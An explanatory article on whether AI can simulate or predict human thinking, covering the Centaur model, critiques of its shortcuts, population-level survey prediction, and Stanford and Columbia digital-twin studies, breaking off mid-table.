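# Whether advanced AI can simulate human thinking and predict human minds

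## What it means to simulate a mind or to predict one

Simulating a person's thinking means running a model, now almost always a computer program, whose steps or outputs stand in for the person's. Predicting a person means stating in advance what they will answer, choose or do, and the term also covers forecasts about groups. People often do a little of both, as when they rehearse an awkward conversation or guess what a sister would like for her birthday. Social scientists have done it more formally for decades, using models with hand-written rules for behaviour, such as how a buyer weighs price against quality or when a voter stays at home. Two newer approaches are more ambitious. One is to train a program on enormous quantities of human writing and then ask it to respond as a person would. The other is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a working copy of it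 in software. For human brains, this so far exists only in theory.

Simulation and prediction are each possible without the other. An insurer can predict next year's car crashes quite well without modelling any driver's thoughts, while a faithful working copy of a brain might still get the original's next remark wrong if the two had diverged since the copy was made. Whether advanced AI can simulate or predict human minds therefore depends on what the model has to reproduce and how close a match counts as success.

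### Four targets

The least demanding target is the spread of answers in a population, meaning the share of adults who would say yes, no or don't know to a question. This doesn't require knowing who would give which answer. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, split this target into matching the average answer to each question and matching how answers vary around that average. A model can match the average and still make a country look far more unanimous than it is. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reports that AI estimates of public opinion tend to understate disagreement and stereotype groups.

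Predicting one particular person's answers is harder than matching the totals for a population. Ahn and colleagues illustrate this with a set of predictions that matches the population perfectly. If the predictions are shuffled at random among the people, the totals stay the same, but the predictions are no longer matched to the right people. Researchers seldom check whether predictions match individuals. Of 52 empirical papers Ahn and colleagues found that used language models in place of human respondents, six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

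Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* that a model can predict individuals well and still get the population wrong. Suppose each of a hundred people has a 70% chance of voting yes. The best single guess for each person is yes, so a model that adds up those guesses forecasts a vote of 100 to 0, when the real vote would be near 70 to 30.

A third target is the steps of a person's reasoning: which considerations came up, in what order, and which were decisive. Two people can give the same answer for different reasons, and a model can reach it in a way that neither of them did. Philosophers of science disagree about how much that matters. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, describes the reliabilists, who hold that a good track record is enough to justify a model whose workings nobody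 understands. Their opponents reply that flawed procedures can also produce correct results, so the justification must also cover how the model works. The reliabilists' best answer is that sustained predictive success is itself a sign that the model has captured the causes at work. That argument has some force where the successes are many and varied, but much less in a new kind of situation, where the model has no track record. Flórez Sánchez also warns against assuming, without further scrutiny, that success in one mental domain carries over to another. How a model reaches its answer hardly matters for forecasting a poll, but it is essential to a claim about how somebody thinks.

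The most demanding target is the exact course of activity in a person's brain, down to which cells fire and when. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom use "simulation" for models that mimic outward results and "emulation" for those that mimic the inner causes, at some suitable level of detail. They do not require an emulation to follow the exact course of the original brain's activity, and they expect the two to diverge because of noise or because of chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially.

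### Three standards of success

Suppose a friend has two job offers, one at the hospital near her parents and a better-paid one at a start-up three hundred miles away. She goes back and forth for a week. If somebody could rerun that week many times, she would take the hospital job in about seven runs out of ten. This time, she takes the hospital job.

The strictest standard requires the same outcome, so the model has to predict the hospital. A looser standard requires only a typical outcome, something she might well have done. Over ten runs, a model that meets it would predict the hospital about seven times and the start-up about three. Each start-up prediction would fail the strictest standard, even though that choice would be in character for her. The last standard requires only an equally good outcome, however it is reached. A careers program that found a third job she would never have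 considered, but that would have suited her just as well, would meet this standard but not the other two.

A poor model of a person can also predict her choice correctly. A crude rule that people choose the job closest to their family gives the right answer about the friend, so in this case it passes the strictest test. But it would give that answer ten times out of ten, which makes it a poor model of someone who was torn. And if a conversation with a former colleague about night shifts settled the matter, the rule doesn't capture her reasoning at all.

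The typical-outcome standard is hard to check because she decides only once. Researchers could instead test the model on many smaller choices, or ask people who know her. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a personalised Turing test, which an emulation passes if outsiders familiar with the person cannot tell whose responses they are reading. Such judges can say whether a response is plausible, but they are badly placed to say whether it comes up as often as it should. A model that chose the start-up every time might still convince them in any one test. For emulations, the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap adopts a version of the typical-outcome standard, under which the copy should stay within the range expected of the original if it had met with the same noise. Sandberg and Bostrom also suggest making this precise by requiring the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so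 that the copy's behaviour would be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

A pocket calculator already meets the standard of an equally good outcome for arithmetic, though it doesn't work the way a schoolchild does. The standard is most useful for judging new ideas, because their worth does not depend on whether a particular person would have had them. Meeting any of these standards does not settle whether a program is really thinking.

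### Language models and what assistant training changes

Most recent work on how populations and individuals answer questions uses a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, explains the process for researchers outside computer science. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", it might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men". The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually comes next would get a slightly higher probability. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned many of the patterns in human writing.

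To produce text, the program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. At low temperature, it nearly always draws the most likely token, so the same question gets much the same answer every time. At higher temperature, the answers vary more. Anyone who wants a typical outcome, with the right mix of hospital and start-up, has to consider the temperature as well as the model.

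A model fresh from this training is called a base model, and it only continues text. Given the words "I have two job offers and I can't", it may continue with a diary entry, a letter to an advice column or a forum post, including spelling mistakes. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on examples of helpful conversation, and usually also by having people compare pairs of answers and training the model to produce the preferred kind more often. Given the same opening words, the assistant offers to help weigh up the jobs. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on other material, such as the choices people made in psychology experiments. More often they leave the model unchanged and use the prompt (the text the model receives) to describe a person, called a persona, and instruct the model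 to answer as that person would.

Assistant training makes a model easier to use but also narrows the range of its answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares one model, Qwen3-14B, before and after this training, using ten sampled answers to each of 200 questions. When the answers were grouped by similar wording, the base model's ten answers formed 9.26 groups on average, and the assistant's formed 3.58. All ten of the assistant's answers fell into a single group on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model. Because the grouping relied on shared pairs of words, some of the lost variety may have been in phrasing rather than content.

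*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models reproduce the spread of real human answers, gives more direct evidence. Base models did better on questions where people's answers varied widely, and assistants did better where people mostly agreed. This is unsurprising, because next-token prediction rewards a model for putting some probability on everything people actually write, whereas assistant training favours one confident reply.

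### Scoring a model against people who change their answers

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question again later. How often they do is called retest agreement. In one set of personality data that *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) uses, people who met an identically worded item twice gave the same answer about 73% of the time. The language models in the comparison ranged from 54%, for a Qwen model, to 99%, for a Gemma model. The Gemma model is too consistent to be an accurate imitation of a human respondent.

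People don't always give the same answer twice, which makes a model's raw accuracy hard to interpret, so many researchers correct for this inconsistency. Suppose a person repeats 80% of her answers two weeks later, and a model matches 68% of them. Dividing the model's rate by hers gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85 (0.68 / 0.80). A value of 1 means the model matches a person's answers as often as the person repeats them. Park and colleagues preregistered this ratio as a measure for their digital twins, models that receive data about one real person and answer as that person would.

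Normalised accuracy can exceed 1, because a model can predict a person's answers more accurately than she repeats them. For example, someone who answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, independently on each occasion, gives the same answer on two occasions 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for two yeses, plus 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for two noes). A model that always guesses "yes" is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.10.

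| How often she says "yes" | She agrees with herself | Always guessing "yes" is right | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 1.15 |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 1.10 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Always guessing a person's most common answer to a question matches her answer at least as often as her own second answer does, because her second answer varies randomly, just like her first, while the guess stays fixed. With any number of answer options, the probability of her most common answer is at least as large as the sum of the squared probabilities of all her answers, which is the rate at which she agrees with herself. The two are equal only when she always gives the same answer, or when she gives each of her answers equally often.

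Normalised accuracy also depends on how long the researchers wait before asking again, because people change more of their answers over two years than over two weeks. If the person in the earlier example repeated only 75% of her answers, the model's normalised accuracy would rise from 0.85 to 0.91, even though its raw accuracy was still 68%.

The ratio does not show whether a model predicts better than a guess that ignores the person. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed an earlier evaluation of digital twins, the language model reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, while predicting the average answer of the other participants for everyone reached 92.6%. In the latest version of their paper, Park and colleagues report raw accuracy in the main text, next to the participants' retest figure, and put the normalised values in an appendix.

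A model's predictions can have a small average error even if the model cannot tell one person from another. When most people answer close to the average, a model can keep its errors small by predicting roughly the average for everyone. Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether the people with higher predicted answers actually give higher answers, so it can be low even when the average error is small. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examines one survey question about attitudes to change in a test with 30 respondents and 31 models. One model's mean answer was 1.99, against 2.07 for the humans, because it answered "2" in 552 of 560 tries, regardless of which person it was simulating. Across the models, the correlation between the answers they gave for a person and that person's real answer averaged 0.05, and the highest was 0.26.

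Correlation has a ceiling, which researchers can estimate by asking people the same questions twice. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61.2% of the variation around each question's average was stable in a survey that about 2,000 people answered twice, roughly four weeks apart. The rest changed between the two occasions, so no model could have predicted it from earlier information. The highest correlation any model could reach with the variation around those averages is therefore the square root of 0.612, or about 0.78.

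## Models trained on the choices of many people

Unlike most ordinary writing, psychology experiments record exactly which options a person had and which one they chose, often hundreds of times for each participant. In July 2025, a team led by Marcel Binz at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, published Centaur, a language model they had fine-tuned on the results of 160 such experiments. Earlier models of human choice each covered a single kind of task, but Binz's team wanted one model that could predict behaviour in any experiment researchers can describe in words.

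### How Centaur learned to predict a choice

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained their model on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people. They rewrote every experiment as plain text, with each participant's whole session in a single document. In a typical document, instructions about two slot machines, B and C, are followed by a record of each key press and what it won or lost. In other experiments, people choose between lotteries, forecast the weather from tarot cards, or pick the odd one out of a tablet, a fox and a vent.

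The team built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with about 70 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. They left these unchanged and trained a small set of new parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The model still had to predict the next token, but only tokens that stood for a participant's choice counted towards the score, so it learned to predict people's choices rather than the wording of the instructions.

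The score for each choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it beforehand. A choice the model rated as certain scores 0 and a very unlikely one scores high, so lower scores are better. Suppose the model gives slot machine B a probability of 0.64 and machine C 0.36. The score is 0.45 (−ln 0.64) if the participant presses B and 1.02 (−ln 0.36) if she presses C. A model that gave each machine a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69 either way.

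This rule penalizes overconfidence. Suppose someone presses B 70% of the time, in no particular pattern. A model that gives B a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives B a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, about twice the loss from guessing, because it incurs a large loss whenever the person presses C. A model minimizes its average loss by reporting the true frequencies, so the score measures whether it meets the typical-outcome standard, and a model can score well without being able to predict each choice.

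Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Its average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. A model that gave a probability of 0.64 to every choice participants actually made would have the same average as Centaur, and the equivalent probability for the specialised models is 0.57. Centaur's predictions of most single choices are therefore still quite uncertain.

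The comparison also somewhat favours Centaur. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit their models to each participant separately, but this test required one set of parameter values for everybody. Centaur could adapt to each participant because the prompt included that person's earlier choices.

Centaur predicted how people would play four economic games with 64% accuracy. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes this as accuracy of up to 64% across a series of experiments, but the figure comes from that one test. Accuracy fell to 35% when an artificial player with matching statistics replaced the people. Human observers in the original study had the same difficulty with artificial players, so the drop is evidence in favour of Centaur as a model of human thinking.

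### Altered stories and unseen tasks

Predicting new participants in a familiar experiment is the easiest test, and Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that Psych-101 did not contain. In the two-step task, participants choose a spaceship, travel to one of two planets and ask an alien there for treasure. Other researchers had run the same task with magic carpets instead of spaceships. Centaur was trained only on the spaceship version, but its average prediction error on the carpet version (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) was 0.51, against 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a specialised model. Binz and colleagues also used a gambling game with three options, while similar games in Psych-101 never had three. The error there was 0.42 for Centaur, 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for the specialised model, which was not much better than guessing (1.10).

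Both of those tasks closely resemble the training data. Logical reasoning is less similar, because the team deliberately excluded it from Psych-101. Centaur still predicted people's answers to questions based on a law school admission test better than Llama did, with a prediction error of 1.65 compared with 1.92, though the team had no specialised model to compare it with.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a later, larger test, reported in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled a second dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. On Psych-201 tasks that were new to Centaur, the fine-tuning improved predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10.

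Centaur's size seems to matter mainly for predicting choices in unfamiliar experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, which contains ten million recorded choices. On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur if it had enough additional trainable parameters. Eight models that they compared closely all had average prediction errors between 0.509 and 0.537 on familiar experiments. On eighteen unfamiliar experiments, the same eight had errors between 0.788 and 1.033, and the largest in each family did best. Only three of the fourteen predicted choices in the unfamiliar experiments better than a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned on choices.

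### Whether the model uses the task

A low log loss does not show that a model is responding to the experiment. People tend to repeat their choices, so a model can predict them well without any information about what the keys do. If someone presses the same key as last time on nine trials out of ten, a rule that always gives the previous key a probability of 0.9 has an average log loss of 0.33, less than half that of guessing.

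Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns of this sort. They separated the task description from the record of earlier choices. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models when the prompt contained no task description, and on some other tasks it did worse than them when the choice history was removed.

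In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) of Zhejiang University in China went further and replaced the instructions with false ones. They used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one condition, they removed the instructions but kept the record of each trial. In another, they kept only the participant's key presses. In the condition that attracted the most attention, the new instructions told the model always to output the letter J, whatever else the text contained. (Live Science describes this as an instruction to choose option A.) A model that followed the instruction would have predicted J every time and scored badly against the real choices.

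Centaur instead continued to score better than the specialised models on all four tasks, both with false instructions and with none. When only the key presses were left, it still did better on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But Centaur scored significantly worse in all three altered conditions than with the original text, so it was making some use of the removed text.

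The false-instruction test is weaker evidence than it appears. The people whose choices Centaur had to predict never saw the instruction to press J, and their session records showed them pressing other keys. A good forecaster who read such a record would conclude that the participant was not following the instruction, and Centaur's training rewarded that kind of inference. The test does show that Centaur follows instructions poorly, which matters to researchers who want to predict how people would respond to untested instructions.

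Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut explanation more broadly, using eight of their own Centaur-style models on 27 experiments. They removed information from the prompt in stages and measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained. Suppose the prediction error is 0.69 for guessing, 0.45 with the full prompt, and 0.49 with the reduced prompt. The model then keeps 0.20 of its original 0.24 advantage, or about 83%.

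| What the prompt still contained | Share of the advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Trial format and choices, with stimuli and feedback replaced by vague phrases | −0.12 |
| Choice history, with a minimal list of the available keys | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced the models' performance only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found. But the models did worse than guessing once phrases such as "some points" replaced the actual stimuli and results. Oh and Gobet attribute 75.7% of the total loss to that replacement. They reproduced Xie and Zhu's success with choice history alone on the two sequential tasks that both teams had examined, but the result did not hold on average across all 27 tasks.

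These results make it hard to argue that models of this type generally ignore the task. They are less useful for estimating how much of human behaviour a person's past choices could predict, since the models may have failed partly because their training included no prompts this vague. A model trained from the start on choice histories alone would give a better estimate.

In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials. The models' predictions hardly changed in the odd-one-out task, where each trial is independent. They did change in a task about choosing between money now and money later, where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer, so the models had apparently learned when order matters.

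### Running the model on its own

In most of these tests, the model is given what the person has actually done so far and predicts only the next choice. In a simulation, the model's own earlier choices become the history. The rule that repeats the last key nine times out of ten predicts a real participant quite well, because her record already reflects what she has learned about the machines. But when the rule generates a whole sequence of choices, it switches at random and never learns which machine pays.

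Binz and colleagues ran Centaur alone in some experiments. In the horizon task, where people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and have either one free choice or six, Centaur earned an average reward of 54.12 and people earned 52.78. It also explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did. In the two-step task, its simulated runs showed a mixture of learning strategies similar to that of human participants.

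Namazova and colleagues re-examined the horizon task and reached a less favourable conclusion. People are more willing to try an inferior-looking machine when they have six choices left, because they can use what they learn. Centaur earned about as much as people did, but its runs did not show this effect, and its choices did not improve over the trials as people's did.

In another of their tests, one slot machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two rates swapped after trial 50. Centaur predicted the next choice in this game better than the original Llama did, but when it played the game itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. The comparison data came from a standard learning model, not people, so this result is clearer evidence that Centaur fails to adapt than that it behaves differently from humans. For the third test, Namazova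 and colleagues used human data from a card-sorting task that Centaur had not been trained on, in which players have to work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking with the old rule and by abandoning the right one.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news article from Science. They could also prompt it to report reaction times of one millisecond. Nothing in a language model corresponds to the limits of human memory or the speed of nerves, so it reproduces those limits only where its training data show them. Centaur would therefore be useless for finding the point at which a memory task becomes too hard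 for people.

### Prediction and explanation

Even a model that passed all these tests might not explain anything. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanation is the main goal of cognitive science and that successful prediction does not imply it. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which show the same time but work quite differently inside.

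Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that a theory of the mind has to rule out some behavior. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur's training method would work just as well on invented data showing that pattern. Its success with real data therefore doesn't show that it has the structure of a human mind. Orr and colleagues also note that Centaur's parameters stay fixed after training, whereas people keep learning, and that the model doesn't specify how long any mental step should take.

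Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to show that a model can closely fit human choices without any training on them. They gave five general language models a description of the two-step task and found that some came close to Centaur's reported fit. But they could not read the models' probabilities directly, so they estimated them from 150 answers for each choice. These estimates are rough because the answers were drawn at a temperature of zero, where they barely vary.

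In an interview with The New York Times (2025), Binz agreed that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, at least "not out of the box", but said he hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories. Oh and Gobet propose the same role for their smaller models. If such a model predicts people's choices much better than the best theory does, there must be a pattern in the behaviour that the theory does not account for. Psychologists can then look for that pattern in the choices where the model's predictions most outperform the theory's.

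In an example from the original Centaur paper, participants chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The team used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It produced the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a formal model, this rule fitted the data better than three existing strategies but much worse than Centaur. The team then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of these, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. A new rule that combined the two considerations matched Centaur's fit and can be written on one line.

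Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, automated most of this process. Their system started from two classic theories of how people compare products. In Take-The-Best, a person goes through the features from most to least reliable and chooses based on the first one that differs. In Tallying, she counts how many features favour each product. Over 25 rounds, with no person involved in the search, AI agents designed experiments for which the current theories made different predictions, ran them on Centaur, kept the theory that did better and rewrote the other.

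The researchers then tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory's predictions of the share of people who would choose each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.021), compared with about 33 points for Take-The-Best (0.110) and 40 for Tallying (0.161). Theories that the same system had found using human participants did slightly better (0.018), but it had derived them from these same ten experiments.

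This is the best evidence so far that an imperfect simulator can help explain people. Jagadish and colleagues suggest that this is possible because, to choose between two theories, the simulator only has to be right where the theories' predictions differ, and can be wrong about much else. The task was also favourable, since it closely resembled one in Psych-101, gave no feedback and had independent trials. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants once the competing theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from the simulator's training data.

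### Predicting how groups respond

Much of the commercial and political interest in simulation is in predicting how groups will behave. For example, a health agency choosing between two leaflets only needs to know which will persuade more people, and errors in predicting individuals can cancel out in that comparison.

The best-known result comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects. A treatment might be a message that some participants read before answering a question, and its effect is the difference between their average answer and that of participants who did not read it. The researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to answer as people with various backgrounds would, with and without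 each treatment. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for studies that had not been published, so GPT-4 cannot simply have remembered the results.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the result is best read as early proof that language models can predict the direction and relative size of many effects. A correlation does not measure whether the predicted effects are the right absolute size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 12, the correlation is 1, although every prediction is three times too large. A high correlation across many topics also does not show that a model can rank ten versions of the same leaflet, because their effects may differ by less than the model's usual error.

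Predicting the full spread of answers is harder than predicting a difference between averages. *SimBench* tests how well models predict this spread across twenty datasets. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than assuming that people choose each option equally often. In the original 2025 comparison, the best model scored 40.8. Larger models did better, but letting a model reason for longer before it answered did not help.

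Newer models are not automatically better at this. Using Psych-201, Binz and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions that had gone through assistant, reasoning or image training. The base model predicted human responses better in almost every pairing. The disadvantage of the assistants also grew over successive generations of Qwen, a family of Chinese open models:

| Generation | How much worse the assistant predicted people than its base model (standard deviations) |
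|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models improved over the same period, so the problem comes from the later training. Giving the same answer too often can explain at most part of the problem, because the assistants' single most likely answer also matched people's choices less often. The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Developers train reasoning models to reach correct answers, but a simulator also has to reproduce people's mistakes.

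On consensus questions, *SimBench* found an advantage for assistants, whereas the Psych-201 comparison found a disadvantage in every domain. But *SimBench* compares distributions of answers across a group, while Psych-201 scores each response in a long individual session. The Psych-201 comparison also covered only open models, so it does not directly measure the leading commercial systems. Still, the models that are easiest for researchers to use as simulated participants are often not the best ones to use. Describing a person to the model did not solve this problem, since details such as age and nationality barely changed how well it predicted individual responses.

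### When simulated participants count as evidence

Suppose a researcher simulates a thousand people and finds that a leaflet makes them more willing to be vaccinated. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to connect such a result to real people. The first is to improve the simulation, through better prompts or fine-tuning, until its answers look interchangeable with human ones, and then use it alone. They consider this reasonable for exploratory work, such as deciding which of fifty leaflets to test, but it offers no statistical guarantee that the simulation will be accurate on the next question. The second is to collect some human answers to the same question and use them to correct the simulated ones, which can support a firm conclusion under stated assumptions.

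The correction measures the model's error on a sample of real people and subtracts it from the model's estimate for the population. Suppose a model simulates 10,000 adults, and 62% of them accept the leaflet's advice. The researcher also asks 500 randomly chosen real adults, of whom 51% accept it. When the model simulates those same 500 people, 60% accept it. The model's figure for this group is nine points too high, so the corrected estimate for the population is 53%. The 500 people must be a random sample of that population, and the researcher must use the same model and prompt throughout.

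The value of the 10,000 simulated answers depends on the correlation, r, between the model's answers and those of the real individuals. With very many simulated answers and the best statistical weighting, the human sample becomes as informative as one of its actual size divided by 1 − r². At 0.26, the highest correlation among the 31 models in *Plausible but Not Valid*, 500 people would be as informative as about 536. At 0.78, roughly the ceiling that Ahn and colleagues estimated for their survey, they would be as informative as nearly 1,300. A model that matches the population average but cannot predict how individuals differ saves almost no interviews.

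A model's past accuracy is a weaker substitute for new human data in a new kind of situation. Centaur could predict a person's next choice in a game that it could not play the way people do, so researchers have to validate a model on the specific quantity they plan to report. For example, a model that predicts average opinion correctly may still be wrong about the effect of a leaflet.

The human data used to test the model must also be data that the model wasn't trained on and that the researcher didn't use to choose the prompt. A researcher who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that best matches a survey needs a second survey to find out whether the match was luck. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), a proposal for running whole cycles of psychological research on simulators, likewise calls for continual calibration against held-out human data.

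Orr and colleagues point out that Centaur reads a written description of each experiment, whereas the people in Psych-101 often saw pictures, heard sounds or had to respond within a fraction of a second. Nobody had given human participants the text version to see whether they behave the same way. Until somebody does, a match or mismatch between Centaur and the original participants could come from the model or from the translation into words, and more data of the same kind would not solve this problem.

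## Models of one particular person

Centaur's only information about a participant is that person's earlier choices in the same experiment. A digital twin is built from far more, often hours of interviews or hundreds of questionnaire answers, and its makers want it to answer new questions on almost any subject as the person would. Companies already sell twins for market research, but two prominent academic tests seem to contradict each other. In 2024, a Stanford team reported that its twins matched people's survey answers about 85% as often as the people repeated their own. In 2025, a team led from Columbia University reported that its twins did barely better than a language model with no information about the person.

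### Building and scoring a twin

Park and colleagues at Stanford wrote a program that interviewed 1,052 American adults aloud. It asked a fixed list of questions from an existing sociology project, beginning with the story of their lives, and a language model chose the follow-up questions. The interviews took about two hours and produced 6,491 words per person on average. The Columbia twins are based on questionnaires with 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and much else, which took people nearly two and a half hours over four sessions. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) uses answers that people had already given to a long-running German household survey, because most companies hold old records of this kind and few can run two-hour interviews. Simile, a company that three of the Stanford researchers founded, also uses data on past behaviour. It collects purchase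 records and runs experiments in which people's choices have real consequences, as its chief executive explains in *Simulation*, a Latent Space podcast interview.

Researchers usually paste the whole record into the prompt of an existing model and add the new question. For the first Stanford twins, GPT-4o also read each transcript four times, as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and wrote up to 20 observations each time. The program then added the most relevant expert's notes to the prompt for each question. The format of the record also makes some difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann compared a written portrait of each person with a plain list of past questions and answers. When they used the full record, the list gave higher accuracy with all three models they tried.

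A fair test needs questions that the record doesn't already answer. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of an interview question with a survey question and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped too much with the interview, leaving 150 survey questions. When a twin's record included the person's other survey answers, they removed the answer the twin had to predict.

For survey questions, Park and colleagues measure accuracy by how often the twin picks exactly the option the person picked. The Columbia team instead gives partial credit for near misses. Its score is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

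### What an interview adds

In the original Stanford result, twins with an interview had a normalised accuracy of about 0.85, compared with about 0.70 for twins with only demographic facts such as age, sex and race. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper about AI copies of personalities, describes this 15-point difference as the best existing estimate of how much an interview adds. It also notes that the test is narrow, since it compares recorded answers and does not measure whether a friend could tell the twin from the person.

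In their latest revision, from November 2026, Park and colleagues rebuilt the twins with Claude Opus 5.5 and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. When participants retook the survey after two weeks, they repeated 79.5% of their answers. The last column gives the normalised accuracy.

| What the prediction used | Same answer as the person | Divided by retest agreement |
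|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer among participants | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Interview and survey answers, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 0.95 |

A normalised accuracy of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everybody the most common answer already scores 0.75. Demographic facts raise the raw accuracy of that baseline by only about one percentage point, and a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves did no better (59.7%). The interview improves accuracy considerably. Together, the interview and survey answers close about 12 of the 19 points between the accuracy achieved with demographic facts and people's own consistency.

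Part of the gain comes from answers that participants had already given or implied in their interviews. Park and colleagues had a language model search 200 participants' transcripts for the answer to each survey question. Participants had stated the answer outright for 10.5% of the questions, and had stated or implied it for 41.4%. One participant mentioned having been on disability benefits for about 17 years, so they almost certainly have no supervisor at work. Facts and self-descriptions were much easier to find than political attitudes. But on the questions where the transcript gave no clear basis for an answer, the interview twins were still about five points more accurate than the demographic ones.

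An interview shorter than two hours may be enough to build a twin. Removing a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the full transcript with bullet points lowered it from 69.4% to 68.7%, so accuracy depended mostly on what people said rather than how they said it.

Interviews also improved predictions of personality scores, but not of choices about money. Participants played five economic games for real stakes, including the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with somebody else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for the demographic twins and 0.29 for the twins with the fullest records. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people repeating the games two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. No participant said in the interview how they would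 play, and the language model found some basis for a guess in only 5.5% of cases.

### The Columbia test

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in Science Advances in 2026) tested twins on a harder task. The researchers invited the people who had answered the 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to online privacy, and 1,784 did. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Some studies followed classic experiments, but others used material that could not have been in any model's training data. GPT-4.1, acting as each participant's twin, then answered the same questions.

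| What the model received | Accuracy (with partial credit) | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
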